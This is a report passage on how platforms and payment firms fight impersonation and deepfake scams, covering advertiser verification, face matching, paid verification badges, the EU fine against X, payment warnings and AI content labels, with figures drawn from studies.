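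The 4.8% also indicates how many advertisers Meta expected to pass verification. In 2024, 55% of its ad revenue came from verified sources and 45%, or about $74 billion, came from others. If Meta lost $7.9 billion, it would keep almost nine tenths of that $74 billion. This loss would be close to the $7 billion a year that Meta estimated it earned from high-risk scam ads, although some of the loss would come from honest businesses that never complete verification.

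Meta's spokesman Andy Stone argues that verification is "not a silver bullet" and works best alongside "other, higher-impact tools". Meta's own tests support the first point, since at least 71% of scam ads stayed up. A partial measure can still be worthwhile, though, and in November 2024 Meta's staff described such checks as "commonly understood to be effective at reducing scam-risks". They planned to announce universal verification in the first half of 2025, but Meta's leadership postponed the announcement and then cancelled it, for reasons not given in the documents.

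Meta has since set a goal of getting 90% of its ad revenue from verified advertisers by the end of 2026, up from 70%. When asked why it did not aim for 100%, the company told The Record that verification works best as part of a "multi-layered, risk-based approach". The remaining 10% would come from businesses that Meta considers low-risk, according to PPC Land.

Google announced universal advertiser verification in 2020 and said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90% of its advertisers. Meta's 90% target is instead a share of revenue, most of which comes from a few large companies. If 100 large advertisers spend $9,000 each and 900 small ones spend $111 each, Meta could reach 90% of revenue by checking only the large ones. The other 900 might include almost every new scam account. In 2022 Meta's staff found that 70% of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or "low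 quality" products. The risk models that decide which small advertisers to check therefore matter more than the 90% target.

Since 2022, Google has accepted ads for financial services in Taiwan only from firms that a Taiwanese regulator has authorised, according to 劉 (2024). This goes beyond an identity check and helps against fake endorsements, because a scammer with a genuine passport still lacks a licence to sell investments. But the rule applies only to ads that Google recognises as financial.

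Some evidence suggests that scammers find Google harder to use. An internal Meta review of online forums for fraudsters concluded in April 2025 that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta's platforms than on Google. Taiwan's financial regulator reported 81,471 scam ads to Meta and 12,772 to Google between April 2023 and May 2025. Neither comparison isolates the effect of identity checks, and the regulator's counts are not adjusted for how many ads each company showed. Google still blocked or removed 8.3 billion ads worldwide in 2025 for breaking its policies, so its identity checks have not made other controls unnecessary.

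### Singapore's order to Meta

Singapore also requires advertisers to verify their identity, but its government has focused more on the impersonation of public figures. Singaporean police reported in February 2024 that more than 90% of the country's social media fraud victims had encountered the scammer on Facebook or Instagram. In September 2025 the police ordered Meta under the Online Criminal Harms Act to curb Facebook ads, accounts and pages that impersonated senior government office holders. Meta faced a fine of up to S$1 million (about $780,000) if it did not comply by the end of the month.

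An order of this kind can cover scams that a company's own rules permit. According to a Meta presentation, 77% of the 146 examples that Singapore's police had sent the company violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". These included fake concert tickets and designer goods at 80% off.

In December 2025, after the order, Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs was still concerned about Meta, telling Reuters that the company's products had "persistently been the most common platforms used by scammers". The ministry had asked Meta for a formal explanation and planned to broaden its verification measures, including some that require facial recognition to prevent the impersonation of public figures.

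### How face matching works

Identity checks establish who is paying for an ad, and face matching establishes who appears in it. A neural network converts each face into a list of numbers and is trained to produce similar lists for pictures of the same person. The system compares the face in an ad with stored pictures of public figures and reports a match if the similarity exceeds a set threshold.

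According to Meta's October 2024 announcement of its tests, its systems first pick out ads that look like scams and seem to show a public figure, then compare the face with that person's profile pictures on Facebook and Instagram. If the faces match and Meta judges the ad to be a scam, it blocks the ad.

Face matching has an advantage over software that looks for traces of AI. As deepfakes improve, they contain fewer traces to find, but a more lifelike fake of Singapore's prime minister looks more like him and is easier to match. Face matching doesn't depend on whether AI made the video, so it also catches scammers who use an ordinary photograph.

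A match does not prove fraud, however. A bank may have hired the celebrity, a newspaper may be advertising an interview, and a fact-checker may be showing the fake to expose it. Meta still has to decide whether the person agreed to appear, and the advertiser's verified identity helps with that decision. An ad with a minister's face is probably genuine if it comes from the ministry's own account and probably fake if it comes from a newly registered clothing shop.

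### Errors and privacy

A strict matching threshold misses faces that are small, blurred or turned away, and a loose one confuses people who look alike. False matches also increase as the system compares each ad with more people. The following example uses invented figures. It assumes that Meta receives 100,000 ads with faces each day, that 500 of them misuse a face in its collection, and that the system recognises 90% of the misused faces it checks and wrongly matches one in a million comparisons.

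| Ads checked | Public figures in the collection | Correct matches | False matches | Fakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 | 1,000 | 450 | 100 | 50 |
| All 100,000 | 10,000 | 450 | 1,000 | 50 |
| 5,000 suspicious ads, including 400 of the fakes | 1,000 | 360 | 5 | 140 |

Meta checks only suspicious ads, which avoids almost all false matches but misses fakes that the initial screening did not flag. These may include the most convincing deepfakes, if the accompanying text looks harmless and the account has a good record.

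Meta says face matching more than doubled the number of celebrity scam ads it caught in tests, but this is hard to interpret without the starting rate. Doubling from 10 to 20 of every 100 such ads would still let 80 through, while doubling from 45 to 90 would let through only 10. The figure also covers Meta's tests in general, so it does not show what the Singapore order achieved.

Face matching cannot help when there is no face to recognise. The fake job ads on the Singapore police's list used company names, and a cloned voice over stock footage would also pass a face check. Face matching also cannot protect people whose photographs are not in the reference collection. Meta compares faces with profile pictures, but Duncan Selbie, the former British health official whom scammers cloned on TikTok, does not use social media. To protect someone like him, Meta would have to get photographs another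 way.

Extending the system to doctors, local business people and other private individuals would strengthen the privacy objections. The software has to measure the faces in a suspicious ad before it can tell whose they are, and these may include models and passers-by who never agreed to it. Meta says it deletes the facial data from each ad after the comparison, whether or not it finds a match, but outsiders cannot easily check this. In 2021, after years of privacy complaints, Meta shut down Facebook's facial recognition for photographs and promised to delete the face templates of more than a billion people. A government that requires face matching for ads could later ask for the same tool to find protesters or critics. A law could limit that risk by restricting the comparison to paid ads and to people who have asked for protection.

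## Paid verification badges on X and Meta

Users see little of the identity checks that Taiwan and Singapore require from advertisers, but they can see a verification badge, the mark beside an account's name. The badge may mean that the platform has confirmed who runs the account, that the holder is well known, or only that somebody has paid for it.

According to *Account Verification on Social Media* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023), Twitter, now X, introduced its blue checkmark in 2009 after deciding that removing impostors one by one was not enough. Until late 2022 it gave the mark free to accounts it considered active, notable and authentic, and holders had to prove their identity, for instance with a photo of a driving licence. The notability rule mattered as much as the identity rule, because many people are called Martin Lewis and could prove it with a passport, but the old badge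 also showed users that an account belonged to the Martin Lewis they had in mind.

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and on 9 November the company began selling the checkmark to anyone for $8 a month, without an identity check. Impostors with badges appeared at once, and Twitter stopped sales two days later. It resumed them on 12 December for accounts that had been active for 30 days and had a working phone number (Powers, Gravel and colleagues, 2024, *I can say I’m John Travolta…but I’m not John Travolta*). Companies got a gold mark and governments a grey one. People who had earned the old badge kept it until April 2023, and on a post it looked exactly like the paid one.

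Xiao and colleagues recount that a *Washington Post* journalist renamed an existing account after the US senator Ed Markey, bought a temporary phone number and received the checkmark despite the new conditions.

Other platforms also changed their rules. By August 2023, when Powers and colleagues finished collecting the policies, the main options looked like this:

| Badge | Who could get it | What the platform relied on | Fee |
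|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, until November 2022 | Notable people and organisations | Identity document | None |
| Twitter, from December 2022 | Any account active for 30 days | Phone number | $8 a month |
| Facebook and Instagram, from February 2023 | Anyone | Government identity document | Monthly subscription |
| LinkedIn, from April 2023 | Many US users and employees of participating companies | Outside identity service, work email or employer's confirmation | None |

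### The fake Eli Lilly account

At 1:36 p.m. Eastern time on 10 November 2022, an account named "Eli Lilly and Company" posted that insulin was now free. The account had the drug maker's logo and a paid checkmark. According to 340B Report, the real company apologised late that afternoon and gave its own handle, @LillyPad. Snopes prints the fake handle as @EliLiIlyandCo, with a capital I in place of one of the l's. A user comparing the two handles could easily have taken the fake one for the official account.

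The fake account's profile described it as a parody, but people who came across the tweet in their feed saw only the name, logo, handle and badge. The tweet drew more than 1,500 retweets and 10,000 likes before Twitter removed it, according to Pharmaceutical Processing World. Xiao and colleagues report that the removal took about eight hours and that patients and health workers responded with both hope and confusion.

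The best-known claim about the case is that the tweet wiped billions off Eli Lilly's market value, as in the headline of Advisory Board's *How a fake tweet cost Eli Lilly billions* (2022). The shares fell by about 4% on Friday 11 November, to $352.36, but the timing makes simple deception an unlikely cause. Anyone who believed the tweet could have sold on Thursday, when the New York market stayed open for more than two hours after it appeared, and Lilly published its apology before trading resumed on Friday. By midday on Monday the price had regained only about a fifth of the loss, although the hoax was widely known by then. The tweet may have hurt the shares by drawing attention to insulin prices, or the fall may have had other causes. Xiao and colleagues note that wider movements in health-care shares make the tweet's effect hard to isolate.

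The harm to Twitter is clearer. It lost a large advertiser, at least for a time, over a badge that sold for $8. According to Advisory Board, Lilly suspended all its activity and advertising on the platform.

The impostor used a name, a logo and one sentence, with no AI. The case therefore shows how a badge can help impersonation in general, though how much the badge contributed is uncertain because nobody posted the same tweet from an account without a checkmark. An AI-made video of the company's chief executive would have given readers one more reason to believe the announcement.

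### What a subscription does to ranking

The Lilly impostor paid for a verification badge. From January 2023, paying subscribers also got priority for their posts. Two months later, Twitter published code that multiplied the score of a subscriber's post by 4 for people who followed the account and by 2 for people who did not. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports that subscribers' posts could also reach strangers without the usual condition that somebody in the viewer's network had liked the post or followed its author.

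The invented bank notice and fake giveaway from earlier illustrate what such multipliers can do if the viewer follows the bank but not the scammer. This example combines the 2023 multipliers with the 2026 weights, so it does not reconstruct any feed that people saw.

| Who subscribes | Score of the bank's notice | Score of the fake giveaway |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.028 | 0.100 |
| Only the bank | 0.112 | 0.100 |
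| Only the scammer | 0.028 | 0.200 |
| Both | 0.112 | 0.200 |

A paid badge ranks a bank's real account above a fake one only if the bank pays and the scammer does not. A fee of $8 a month would hardly deter a scammer.

A paid badge that boosts a post's reach puts the post in front of people who may never look at the badge, while a badge that only informs affects only the people who notice it and think they know what it means.

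Doubling a post's score does not necessarily double its reach, as the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University stresses. If a feed had room only for posts that scored above 0.15, the bank's notice would stay out even if its score quadrupled. Data from February 2023 suggest that the boost may have done little. In a regression on about 2,700 accounts, *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* found that a Twitter Blue badge had no significant effect on how many users the ranked feed exposed to an account (p = 0.39). An interaction with Musk was associated with exposure to about four more users per thousand. The measure counts the users an account reached, so it would miss a boost that moved a post higher in feeds where it already appeared.

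The code that X released in September 2025 no longer contains the fixed multipliers. Bekavac and Mayer traced that code backwards from the finished feed, setting aside parts that no running system calls, and found that the author's subscription badge is still an input to the model that predicts responses. The model is not public, so the badge could raise a post's score, lower it or hardly change it. The release also still includes an older service that places subscribers' posts first by default, and the code for push notifications still calls that service.

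Reports on the ranker that X published in January 2026 are hard to reconcile. According to PPC Land, X replaced its hand-written rules with a model based on Grok, the company's chatbot technology. VentureBeat reports that each account starts with a base score before the system judges the post, and that subscribers start higher. A fixed advantage like this would be a hand-written rule, so it is unclear whether X's current system gives subscribers a direct boost.

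The evidence is stronger for replies. In 2023, Twitter's subscription page advertised priority for subscribers' replies. *In Bad Faith* (2026) examined replies to popular posts by mainstream media and government accounts. Replies from verified accounts appeared at position 32.8 on average, compared with 59.8 for the others. The comparison does not rule out other explanations, since subscribers may also reply sooner or have more followers. If the badge is responsible, it would help an impostor who poses as a bank's help desk and answers customers beneath the bank's own posts.

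Scammers can buy reach through either ads or a subscription. Meta's internal estimates imply that scam ads cost about $1.28 per thousand impressions, so $8, the monthly price of a subscription to X, would buy roughly 6,250 impressions on Meta. The subscription is the better deal if it brings more extra views than that in a month, and nobody reviews the individual posts as ads. Bekavac and Mayer report that the consumer organisation BEUC argues X should have to label boosted posts as advertising. X could answer that the DSA defines an ad as something shown in return for payment specifically for promoting it, while a subscriber pays the same fee whatever they post.

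Musk argues that charging for verification makes fake accounts expensive. In March 2023 he said that only verified accounts would be recommended in the "For You" feed, which he called the only way to stop bots from flooding it, according to Fortune (2023). At $8 a month each, a network of 100,000 bots would cost $800,000 a month. At the same price, the 73 TikTok accounts that spread fake announcements by Keir Starmer would have cost $584 a month. A fee deters people who need huge numbers of accounts, but it is less of an obstacle to an impersonator, who may need only one.

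### Whether a badge changes what people believe

Before Twitter sold its checkmark, two experiments found that it made almost no difference to how likely people said they were to act on a tweet. In *Does Being Verified Make You More Credible?*, Vaidya, Votipka and colleagues (2019) tested 748 Americans in 2017 and another 2,041 in 2018. In the larger study, each participant saw one invented tweet, such as a restaurant review or a health warning about coffee. The tweet's author was randomly shown with a checkmark, the words "Verified account" or neither. Participants rated how likely the tweet was to change what they did, such as whether they would eat at the restaurant.

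Among participants who saw a checkmark, 53.4% said they were more likely to act on the tweet, compared with 51.2% of those who saw none. The odds ratio for the checkmark was 1.07, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.88 to 1.31, so a modest effect remains possible. Results for sharing the tweet were similar. Only 1.4% of participants mentioned the checkmark or its absence when they explained their answer.

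Vaidya and colleagues deliberately used unknown authors, so their experiment did not test whether people can tell a familiar person's account from an impersonator's. Their recall results are more relevant to impersonation. Only 55.3% of the participants who saw no checkmark could later pick out the version without one. If people tend not to notice a missing checkmark, a badge on the real Martin Lewis's account will not warn them about a fake.

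In January 2023, after Twitter had changed the meaning of its blue checkmark, Xiao and colleagues asked 299 American adults what the badge required. Some 57% knew that it involved a payment, but 52% thought Twitter still confirmed the holder's identity, so at least 25 people must have believed both. About 80% did not know what the gold mark meant, and 87% did not know what the grey one meant. Most participants (88%) failed an attention check, but the researchers judged the question confusing and found that controlling for it made little difference to the results on Twitter's badge.

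They also found that promotion of a particular cryptocurrency or digital collectible was significantly more common among 157 accounts that bought the badge than among old badge holders or a random sample. The researchers suggest that promoters were paying to look legitimate. The figures do not distinguish honest from fraudulent promotion, and they do not show that any of these accounts impersonated someone.

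Powers and colleagues tested something closer to a real impersonation. In 2023 they showed 1,600 Americans two contradictory posts and randomly chose which one carried a badge. In one version, both posts claimed to come from the same police department. One warned of a bomb threat at a shopping centre, and the other called the reports false. In the other version, two doctors disagreed about coffee.

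The badge changed people's choices. Among participants, 43.9% thought the account with the badge was more likely to be right, 24.1% chose the account without it, and the rest said either could be. This need not contradict the earlier null result, because people who see a single post have nothing to compare it with, whereas these participants were choosing between two rival police accounts. Older people trusted the badge least, with 24.1% of those over 70 favouring the account that had it, compared with 52.1% of those under 30.

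It made no difference whether the posts looked like Facebook, which checked identity documents, or like Twitter, which did not. Participants did know something about the two policies, since 54.2% of those shown Facebook posts defined verification as confirming identity, compared with 25.1% of those shown Twitter posts. They apparently did not use that knowledge until someone explained the rules. The researchers then described an invented policy to each participant and asked again which post was right.

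| Rule in the invented policy | Share who trusted the badge's holder |
|---|---|
| Government identity document | 78.0% |
| Phone number or email | 72.0% |
| Only well-known people and organisations | 80.8% |
| Anyone | 69.3% |
| Free | 76.8% |
| Paid | 73.2% |

The first two differences are statistically significant, but the one for payment is not. People disliked paying for verification, but the payment did not make them distrust the holder. Much of the overall rise from 43.9% to about 75% probably came from the questions, which had drawn attention to the badge. The researchers warn that an impostor could get the same effect by pointing to its checkmark.

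All these experiments used written posts. A deepfake adds a familiar face and voice, so a badge may have less influence than it did between two unknown police accounts. Participants also could not see whether they already followed an account, which helps people recognise authentic accounts on a real platform.

### The European Commission's decision against X

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first penalty under the Digital Services Act. Formal proceedings had begun on 18 December 2023 (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). The Commission found that the checkmark's design was deceptive, that X's advertising database was not transparent enough and that X had denied researchers access to data. The checkmark accounted for €45 million of the fine, according to *Commission Decision, X (formerly Twitter)*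 on the legal blog EU Law Radar.

The Commission found that X breached the DSA by presenting accounts as verified without establishing who was behind them. It did not object to charging for a badge, and the Polish regulator UKE explains in *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025) that the DSA does not require platforms to verify their users. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, adds that the Commission linked the deception to a greater risk of scams, including impersonation fraud.

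The surveys support part of this reasoning. In 2023, between a quarter and a half of Americans surveyed thought the blue checkmark confirmed identity. The lower figure comes from the later survey, so the misunderstanding may have been fading, but the surveys asked different questions and are not directly comparable. The null results of Vaidya and colleagues, which X could cite, concern whether people believe what a verified account posts, while the Commission's complaint is that users misjudge whose account it is. Neither survey shows that anyone lost money because of this misunderstanding.

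Bekavac and Mayer point out that the decision does not require X to change its ranking. X could comply by changing the symbol or explaining it better, and still favour subscribers' posts. At September 2026 exchange rates, the €45 million equals a year's fees from about 535,000 subscribers at $8 a month.

X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to join the case on X's side (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that the Commission had "a solid case" and would defend it in court. If the judges uphold the decision, other platforms that sell badges will have to ensure that "verified" matches the check they perform.

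### Meta Verified and confirmation by outsiders

Meta announced a subscription called Meta Verified in February 2023 and sells it partly as protection against impersonation. Like X, Meta dropped the requirement that holders be notable, but unlike X it still requires an identity document, so the checkmark on Facebook or Instagram is still some evidence of who owns the account. Many users had not noticed that the badge was for sale. Only 10.4% of the people Powers and colleagues asked about Facebook mentioned payment, and 19.3% still thought the badge was for notable accounts.

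That second mistake could help an impostor. Someone who shares a celebrity's name could honestly pass an identity check, and a user who thinks only famous people get badges would take the account for the celebrity's. Powers and colleagues found that restricting badges to well-known people raised trust more than requiring an identity document did, so the misplaced trust could be considerable.

Paid verification also requires potential victims of impersonation, such as a doctor or a local bank manager, to learn of the risk and pay for their own protection. David Taylor-Robinson, whose clone spread on TikTok, had no account there to verify. The badge would not affect most of the paid deepfakes described so far. Karen, the former police officer from Belfast, clicked on an ad that showed Martin Lewis and had no reason to visit his real profile, where a checkmark might have made her wonder why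 the ad came from another account.

LinkedIn lets outside organisations do part of the checking. Users in the United States can prove their identity through CLEAR, a commercial identity service, and some employers confirm their staff through a work email address or a Microsoft system. An employer's confirmation is more useful than a passport check against fake recruiters because it shows that the person works for the company. The Singapore police's list includes some who posed as major technology companies. In the survey by Powers and colleagues, 62 participants wanted platforms to check professional credentials. A hospital could confirm its doctors' employment in the same way, but this would not stop an account without a badge from using a doctor's cloned face.

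Websites have used outside confirmation for much longer. Independent certificate authorities certify who controls a web address, and browsers show the result. Xiao and colleagues compare verification badges to these certificates. Earlier studies cited by Vaidya and colleagues found that people believed a site's content because the browser marked the connection as secure, so users can read too much into a symbol even when an independent check backs it.

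### Whether badges reduce impersonation

None of these studies compares the number of impersonations before and after a platform introduced or changed a badge. The closest thing to a test is Twitter's first paid launch, when impostors with checkmarks appeared so quickly that the company halted sales within two days. This suggests that the earlier identity check had kept impostors from getting checkmarks. The launch does not show how many impostors without a badge there were before it, or how many of the new ones would have impersonated someone even without a badge.

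Even with better checks, badges also would not protect users from hacked accounts, which Xiao and colleagues exclude from the threats that verification is meant to address. Whoever takes over a verified account gets its badge, so a fraudster like the one who hijacked the Canadian air force recruiter's profile would look more trustworthy if the victim had been verified.

Meta could test how well the protection it sells works by offering free subscriptions to a random half of several thousand doctors and journalists, then counting the fake accounts and ads that used each person's name or face over a year. Scammers might move to the people without protection, as they moved ads out of Taiwan, so Meta would also have to compare each group's count with its count from before the trial.

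## Warnings, delays and AI labels

A badge describes an account, but many people who see a fake never look at the account that posted it. Platforms and payment companies can also label a post as AI-made or add friction, meaning a deliberate delay, prompt or warning before a user acts. Most tests of these measures concern false news or scams in general, and only a few used deepfakes.

### Prompts before sharing

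An accuracy prompt asks people to judge whether a headline is true, on the theory that they care about accuracy but don't think about it while scrolling. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which people who first rated the accuracy of unrelated headlines then shared fewer false headlines relative to true ones.

Other prompts appear after somebody has decided to share. *Digital Nudges Using Emotion Regulation to Reduce Online Disinformation Sharing* (2025) tested three kinds on participants who had chosen to share a piece of disinformation. After an existing type of prompt, 77.9% still shared it, compared with 69.8% after a prompt to take another person's perspective and 66.3% after one meant to distract them. These figures probably make the prompts look more effective than they are. Everyone counted had already chosen to share, so any change of mind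 could only lower the number, and some people might have cancelled just because they were asked twice.

Even a modestly effective prompt could matter for a fake that spreads through reposts, because the effect compounds. If a prompt stopped a third of reposts at every step, the third round of reposts would be about 30% of its normal size. A prompt would do nothing against a paid deepfake, whose reach comes from the advertiser's budget. Prompts also seem weak against established habits. *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025), a field experiment on people who followed misinformation accounts, found that nudges did not change whom they followed.

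### Warnings in private chats

In the Austrian study, most of the investment ads that Meta had left up led to a Messenger chat, so a warning there would reach victims after they click the ad but before they pay. Meta said in March 2026 that it was extending Messenger's scam detection to more countries. When a chat with a new contact resembles a common scam, such as a suspicious job offer, Messenger warns the user and offers to have an AI system review recent messages. If the review finds a probable scam, Messenger suggests blocking or reporting the account.

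Meta has added similar warnings elsewhere. WhatsApp shows a safety overview when someone who isn't in a user's contacts adds the user to a group, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *WhatsApp takes down 6.8 million accounts linked to criminal scam centers* (2025). Bitdefender explains that WhatsApp also warns people who start to share their screen with an unknown contact, because scammers use screen sharing to see bank details. On Facebook, Meta is testing alerts for friend requests from accounts that have few mutual friends or list another country as their location. Scammers can avoid the location signal by entering a false country.

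The companies have published little about whether these warnings work. Meta's announcement contains no effect sizes. Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* cites company research and a survey of test users as evidence that its alerts make people more cautious. Google (2025) reports that in a later survey of 5,000 smartphone users in the United States, India and Brazil, Android users said they received fewer scam texts than iPhone users did. That survey compares different people using different phones, so it cannot isolate the effect of a warning.

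Messenger's AI review also needs the user's consent, and someone who trusts the scammer has little reason to submit the conversation for checking. Karen, the former police officer from Belfast, trusted her "bond traders".

### Practice and advance warnings

Field trials outside social media have measured what people do when a scam reaches them. *Building Critical Capabilities to Combat Digital Financial Fraud* (Bird and Mazer, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 27,162 Ugandans who use mobile money, a payment service run through phone networks. Some participants played an audio game about a couple with a small business who face scams, including a call from someone posing as the mobile money provider. Players chose a response under time pressure and heard what happened next. The game taught players to pause, check through a trusted channel, and then refuse, leave or report.

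Six to nine months later, people who had played the game were losing 20% less money to fraud. Text messages with the same advice had no significant effect on people who had not played. The saving per person is small. In Uganda, 9% of digital finance users fall victim to fraud and lose $22 each on average, or about $2 per user, so a 20% cut saves about 40 cents. The game could still pay for itself, as Bird and Mazer estimate that running it nationwide would cost about $30,000 a year if phone companies waived their charges.

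Warnings without practice have worked in some groups. *Calling all fraud fighters* describes a trial of 2,253 people with the US Postal Inspection Service. Mailed warnings cut the share of past victims who responded to another mail scam by five percentage points over four months. The mailings addressed the specific weaknesses that scammers exploit, and the recipients already knew what fraud had cost them. *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* reviews an experiment in which volunteers phoned 895 earlier victims with a warning and tried a mock scam on them two or four weeks later. A warning about a different type of fraud also made people less susceptible. This is encouraging for tackling impersonation scams, because scammers change the celebrity and the story more often than the method.

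*Financial fraud in developing countries* reports an online experiment in Kenya in which common scam-detection tips did not help people tell scams from genuine messages. The tips made people distrust both, partly because official messages often contain the same warning signs as scams. Similarly, anyone who learned to distrust every video of a bank's chief executive would also ignore the bank's real warnings.

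### Warnings and delays at the moment of payment

The main objection to warnings is that they come too late. By then, engagement ranking has shown the fake to people likely to respond, and the scammer has had time to win their trust. Nguyen Manh Tuong, chief executive of the Vietnamese payment app MoMo, compares the payment to the "89th minute of a 90-minute game", according to Index.vn. More than 90% of fraud victims on MoMo sent the money themselves, often after days or weeks of contact on social media, by phone or in chat apps.

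Interviews with Chinese victims in *Mental States* support the objection. About 53% had seen a warning while paying, and 35% skipped it. Some thought it was a general notice or a software fault, and 12% asked the scammer about it.

The researchers then wrote two new warnings based on these interviews and tested them for two months on Alipay, China's largest independent payment service. When Alipay's software flagged a payment as risky, the user saw the existing warning or one of the new ones, chosen at random.

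| Warning | Users | Fraud cases per 1,000 warnings | Safe payments that went ahead per 1,000 warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing: "Beware of Fraud" and a list of scams | About 4 million | 2.4 | 946 |
| New 1: this payment is probably a scam, and the money will be hard to recover | 43,015 | 1.3 | 904 |
| New 2: you may be the victim of a scam, so check the order on the official platform | 153,470 | 1.7 | 909 |

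The paper gives fraud rates of 0.24 for the old warning and 0.13 and 0.17 for the two new ones, without a unit. The table treats these as percentages because the paper's significance tests make sense only if they are. By these rates, the new warnings reduced fraud by 46% and 29% compared with the old one. The paper reports larger improvements, 62.3% and 45.8%, which do not follow from its rates. Everyone in the test saw some warning, so the test did not measure how much fraud the old warning prevented.

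This partly answers the objection, because the new warnings changed the decisions of people who were already about to pay. But they also interrupted safe payments, about 38 for each additional fraud case the first new warning prevented and about 53 for each one the second prevented, though some of those users may have paid later. If a company shows too many warnings, people stop reading them. Britain's Payment Systems Regulator argues that generic warnings cause this fatigue and recommends targeting riskier transfers. *The Impact of Multidimensional Warning Messages on Payment Security Behavior* found that people complied more often with red warnings than with blue ones, and more often with direct instructions than with information.

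A delay doesn't require the victim to believe a warning. Alipay lets users hold a suspicious transfer for up to 24 hours. If the company identifies the recipient as a fraudster in that time, the money goes back to the sender, according to Kapronasia's *Alipay ups its security to prevent scams*. Liu (2018) reported in *Alipay Launches Refund Transfer Function to Avoid Fraud* that Alipay added refunds that year for transfers the police confirm as fraud. Neither article reports how much money these functions saved.

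The best argument for a delay is that scammers rely on haste. In *Modeling Behavioral Signals in Job Scams* (2026), urgency was the cue most clearly associated with payment. A delay would therefore help most against scams such as the "digital arrest", in which fraudsters pose as police officers on a video call and demand an immediate fine. It would have helped Karen less, because her scammers told her the money would be tied up for about a week, and a 24-hour delay would have ended long before she expected any of it back.

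A hold can still help a trusting victim if somebody else reports the scammer in time. If a scammer's account receives money at an even rate for four days before the first report, a 24-hour hold on every transfer could let the payment company return a quarter of the money. However, Alipay's hold is optional, and people who choose it probably have doubts already.

### Whether platforms attach AI labels

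An AI label shows viewers how a picture or video was made. Software can add the label automatically if the file carries a suitable signal. The best-known standard for such signals comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Tools that follow the standard attach signed data about where, when and how the file was created or edited. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) stresses that provenance data describe a file's history and do not prove that its content is true. A genuine recording of a fraudster lying could have flawless provenance data.

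Auditors have tested AI labelling by uploading AI-made files and checking whether platforms labelled them. In autumn 2025, Indicator posted 516 such files on five platforms, which labelled 169 (33%). It repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac et al., 2026) describes a September 2026 test in which 17 files made with ten tools were uploaded.

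| Platform | Share labelled, Indicator, March 2026 | Share labelled, Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (images only) | 82% |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% |
| YouTube | About half | 63% |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| X | Not tested | 41% |

The two audits used different files, so the table does not show that Instagram improved from 14% to 82%. In the September test, the four platforms labelled all seven uploads made with Google's Gemini but only one of the seven made with Kling AI, although Kling's files also carried a machine-readable signal. A scammer can choose a tool whose output platforms often fail to label, or remove C2PA data by taking a screenshot.

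Platforms also remove provenance data from uploaded videos. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), a journalist uploaded an AI-made video to eight platforms. All eight stripped out the provenance marker, and only one disclosed that the video was fake, in the video's description. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that most of the original signals were still disappearing in 2026, apart from those that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools can read. A deepfake downloaded from one platform and posted on another may therefore arrive without the data that would trigger a label.

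Labels are rarer on posts that users encounter. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 public posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube and checked 500 by hand. Searches for words such as "war", "flood" and "trump" led to 43 deepfakes, of which 14 (33%) had a label. With so few posts, the true rate for such searches could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 47%. Among deepfakes in the sample with view counts, the median was 160,000 views. The researchers followed EU guidance and counted any realistic fabricated scene as a deepfake, including invented war footage, so the 33% is not a labelling rate for impersonations.

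Automatic labeling can also mark authentic material as AI-generated. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal when software labels human-made content as AI. A doctor whose real video got such a label on TikTok could not remove the label.

### Whether people notice the label

Rijsbosch and colleagues found that, without opening a post's description, viewers could see 60% of the AI labels recorded on Instagram, 82% on YouTube, and 100% on TikTok and X. But TikTok also lets creators disclose AI in a caption or hashtag instead of using the label. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), a report by AI Forensics, shows that users may have to expand the full text to see such a disclosure.

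Labels are usually easier to notice in experiments than in a real feed. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, put "AI-Generated" in the corner of each labelled image and told participants beforehand that the platform labelled such images. In a feed, people scroll past many posts and nobody tells them to look for labels. Hardly any participants in the badge experiments mentioned the checkmark, so people may overlook AI labels in a feed too.

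### Whether labels change belief, sharing or payment

Höltervennhoff and colleagues showed 1,354 people in the United States and the EU 24 posts each. Half the posts made true claims and half made false ones, and both halves had equal numbers of AI-made and human-made images. Participants rejected 82.1% of the unlabeled false posts with AI-made images and 84.9% of the labeled ones.

Besides producing that small gain, the labels made people less willing to believe true posts with AI-made images and more willing to believe false posts with human-made images. People's overall ability to tell true from false fell slightly, from 0.47 to 0.41 on a scale where zero means guessing. They seem to have read "AI-generated" as "false" and a missing label as a sign of truth.

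The second side effect is a problem when platforms label only some fakes. Suppose that 33 of 100 fakes carry a label and each label reduces belief by 2.8 percentage points, as in this experiment. If the missing label raised belief in the other 67 fakes by 1.4 points, the overall reduction in belief would disappear. A scammer who keeps a deepfake unlabelled might then be better off than on a platform with no labels.

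Explicit warnings have a stronger effect. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed participants a video of an invented person confessing, either a local official who admits taking a bribe or a vegan influencer who admits eating meat. Some participants first read that the platform had flagged the video as a deepfake. The table gives the share who judged the person guilty because of what they saw.

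| Video | No warning | Warning that this video is a deepfake |
|---|---|---|
| Official, deepfake | 86.5% | 47.1% |
| Official, real recording | 89.7% | 65.8% |
| Influencer, deepfake | 87.5% | 56.0% |
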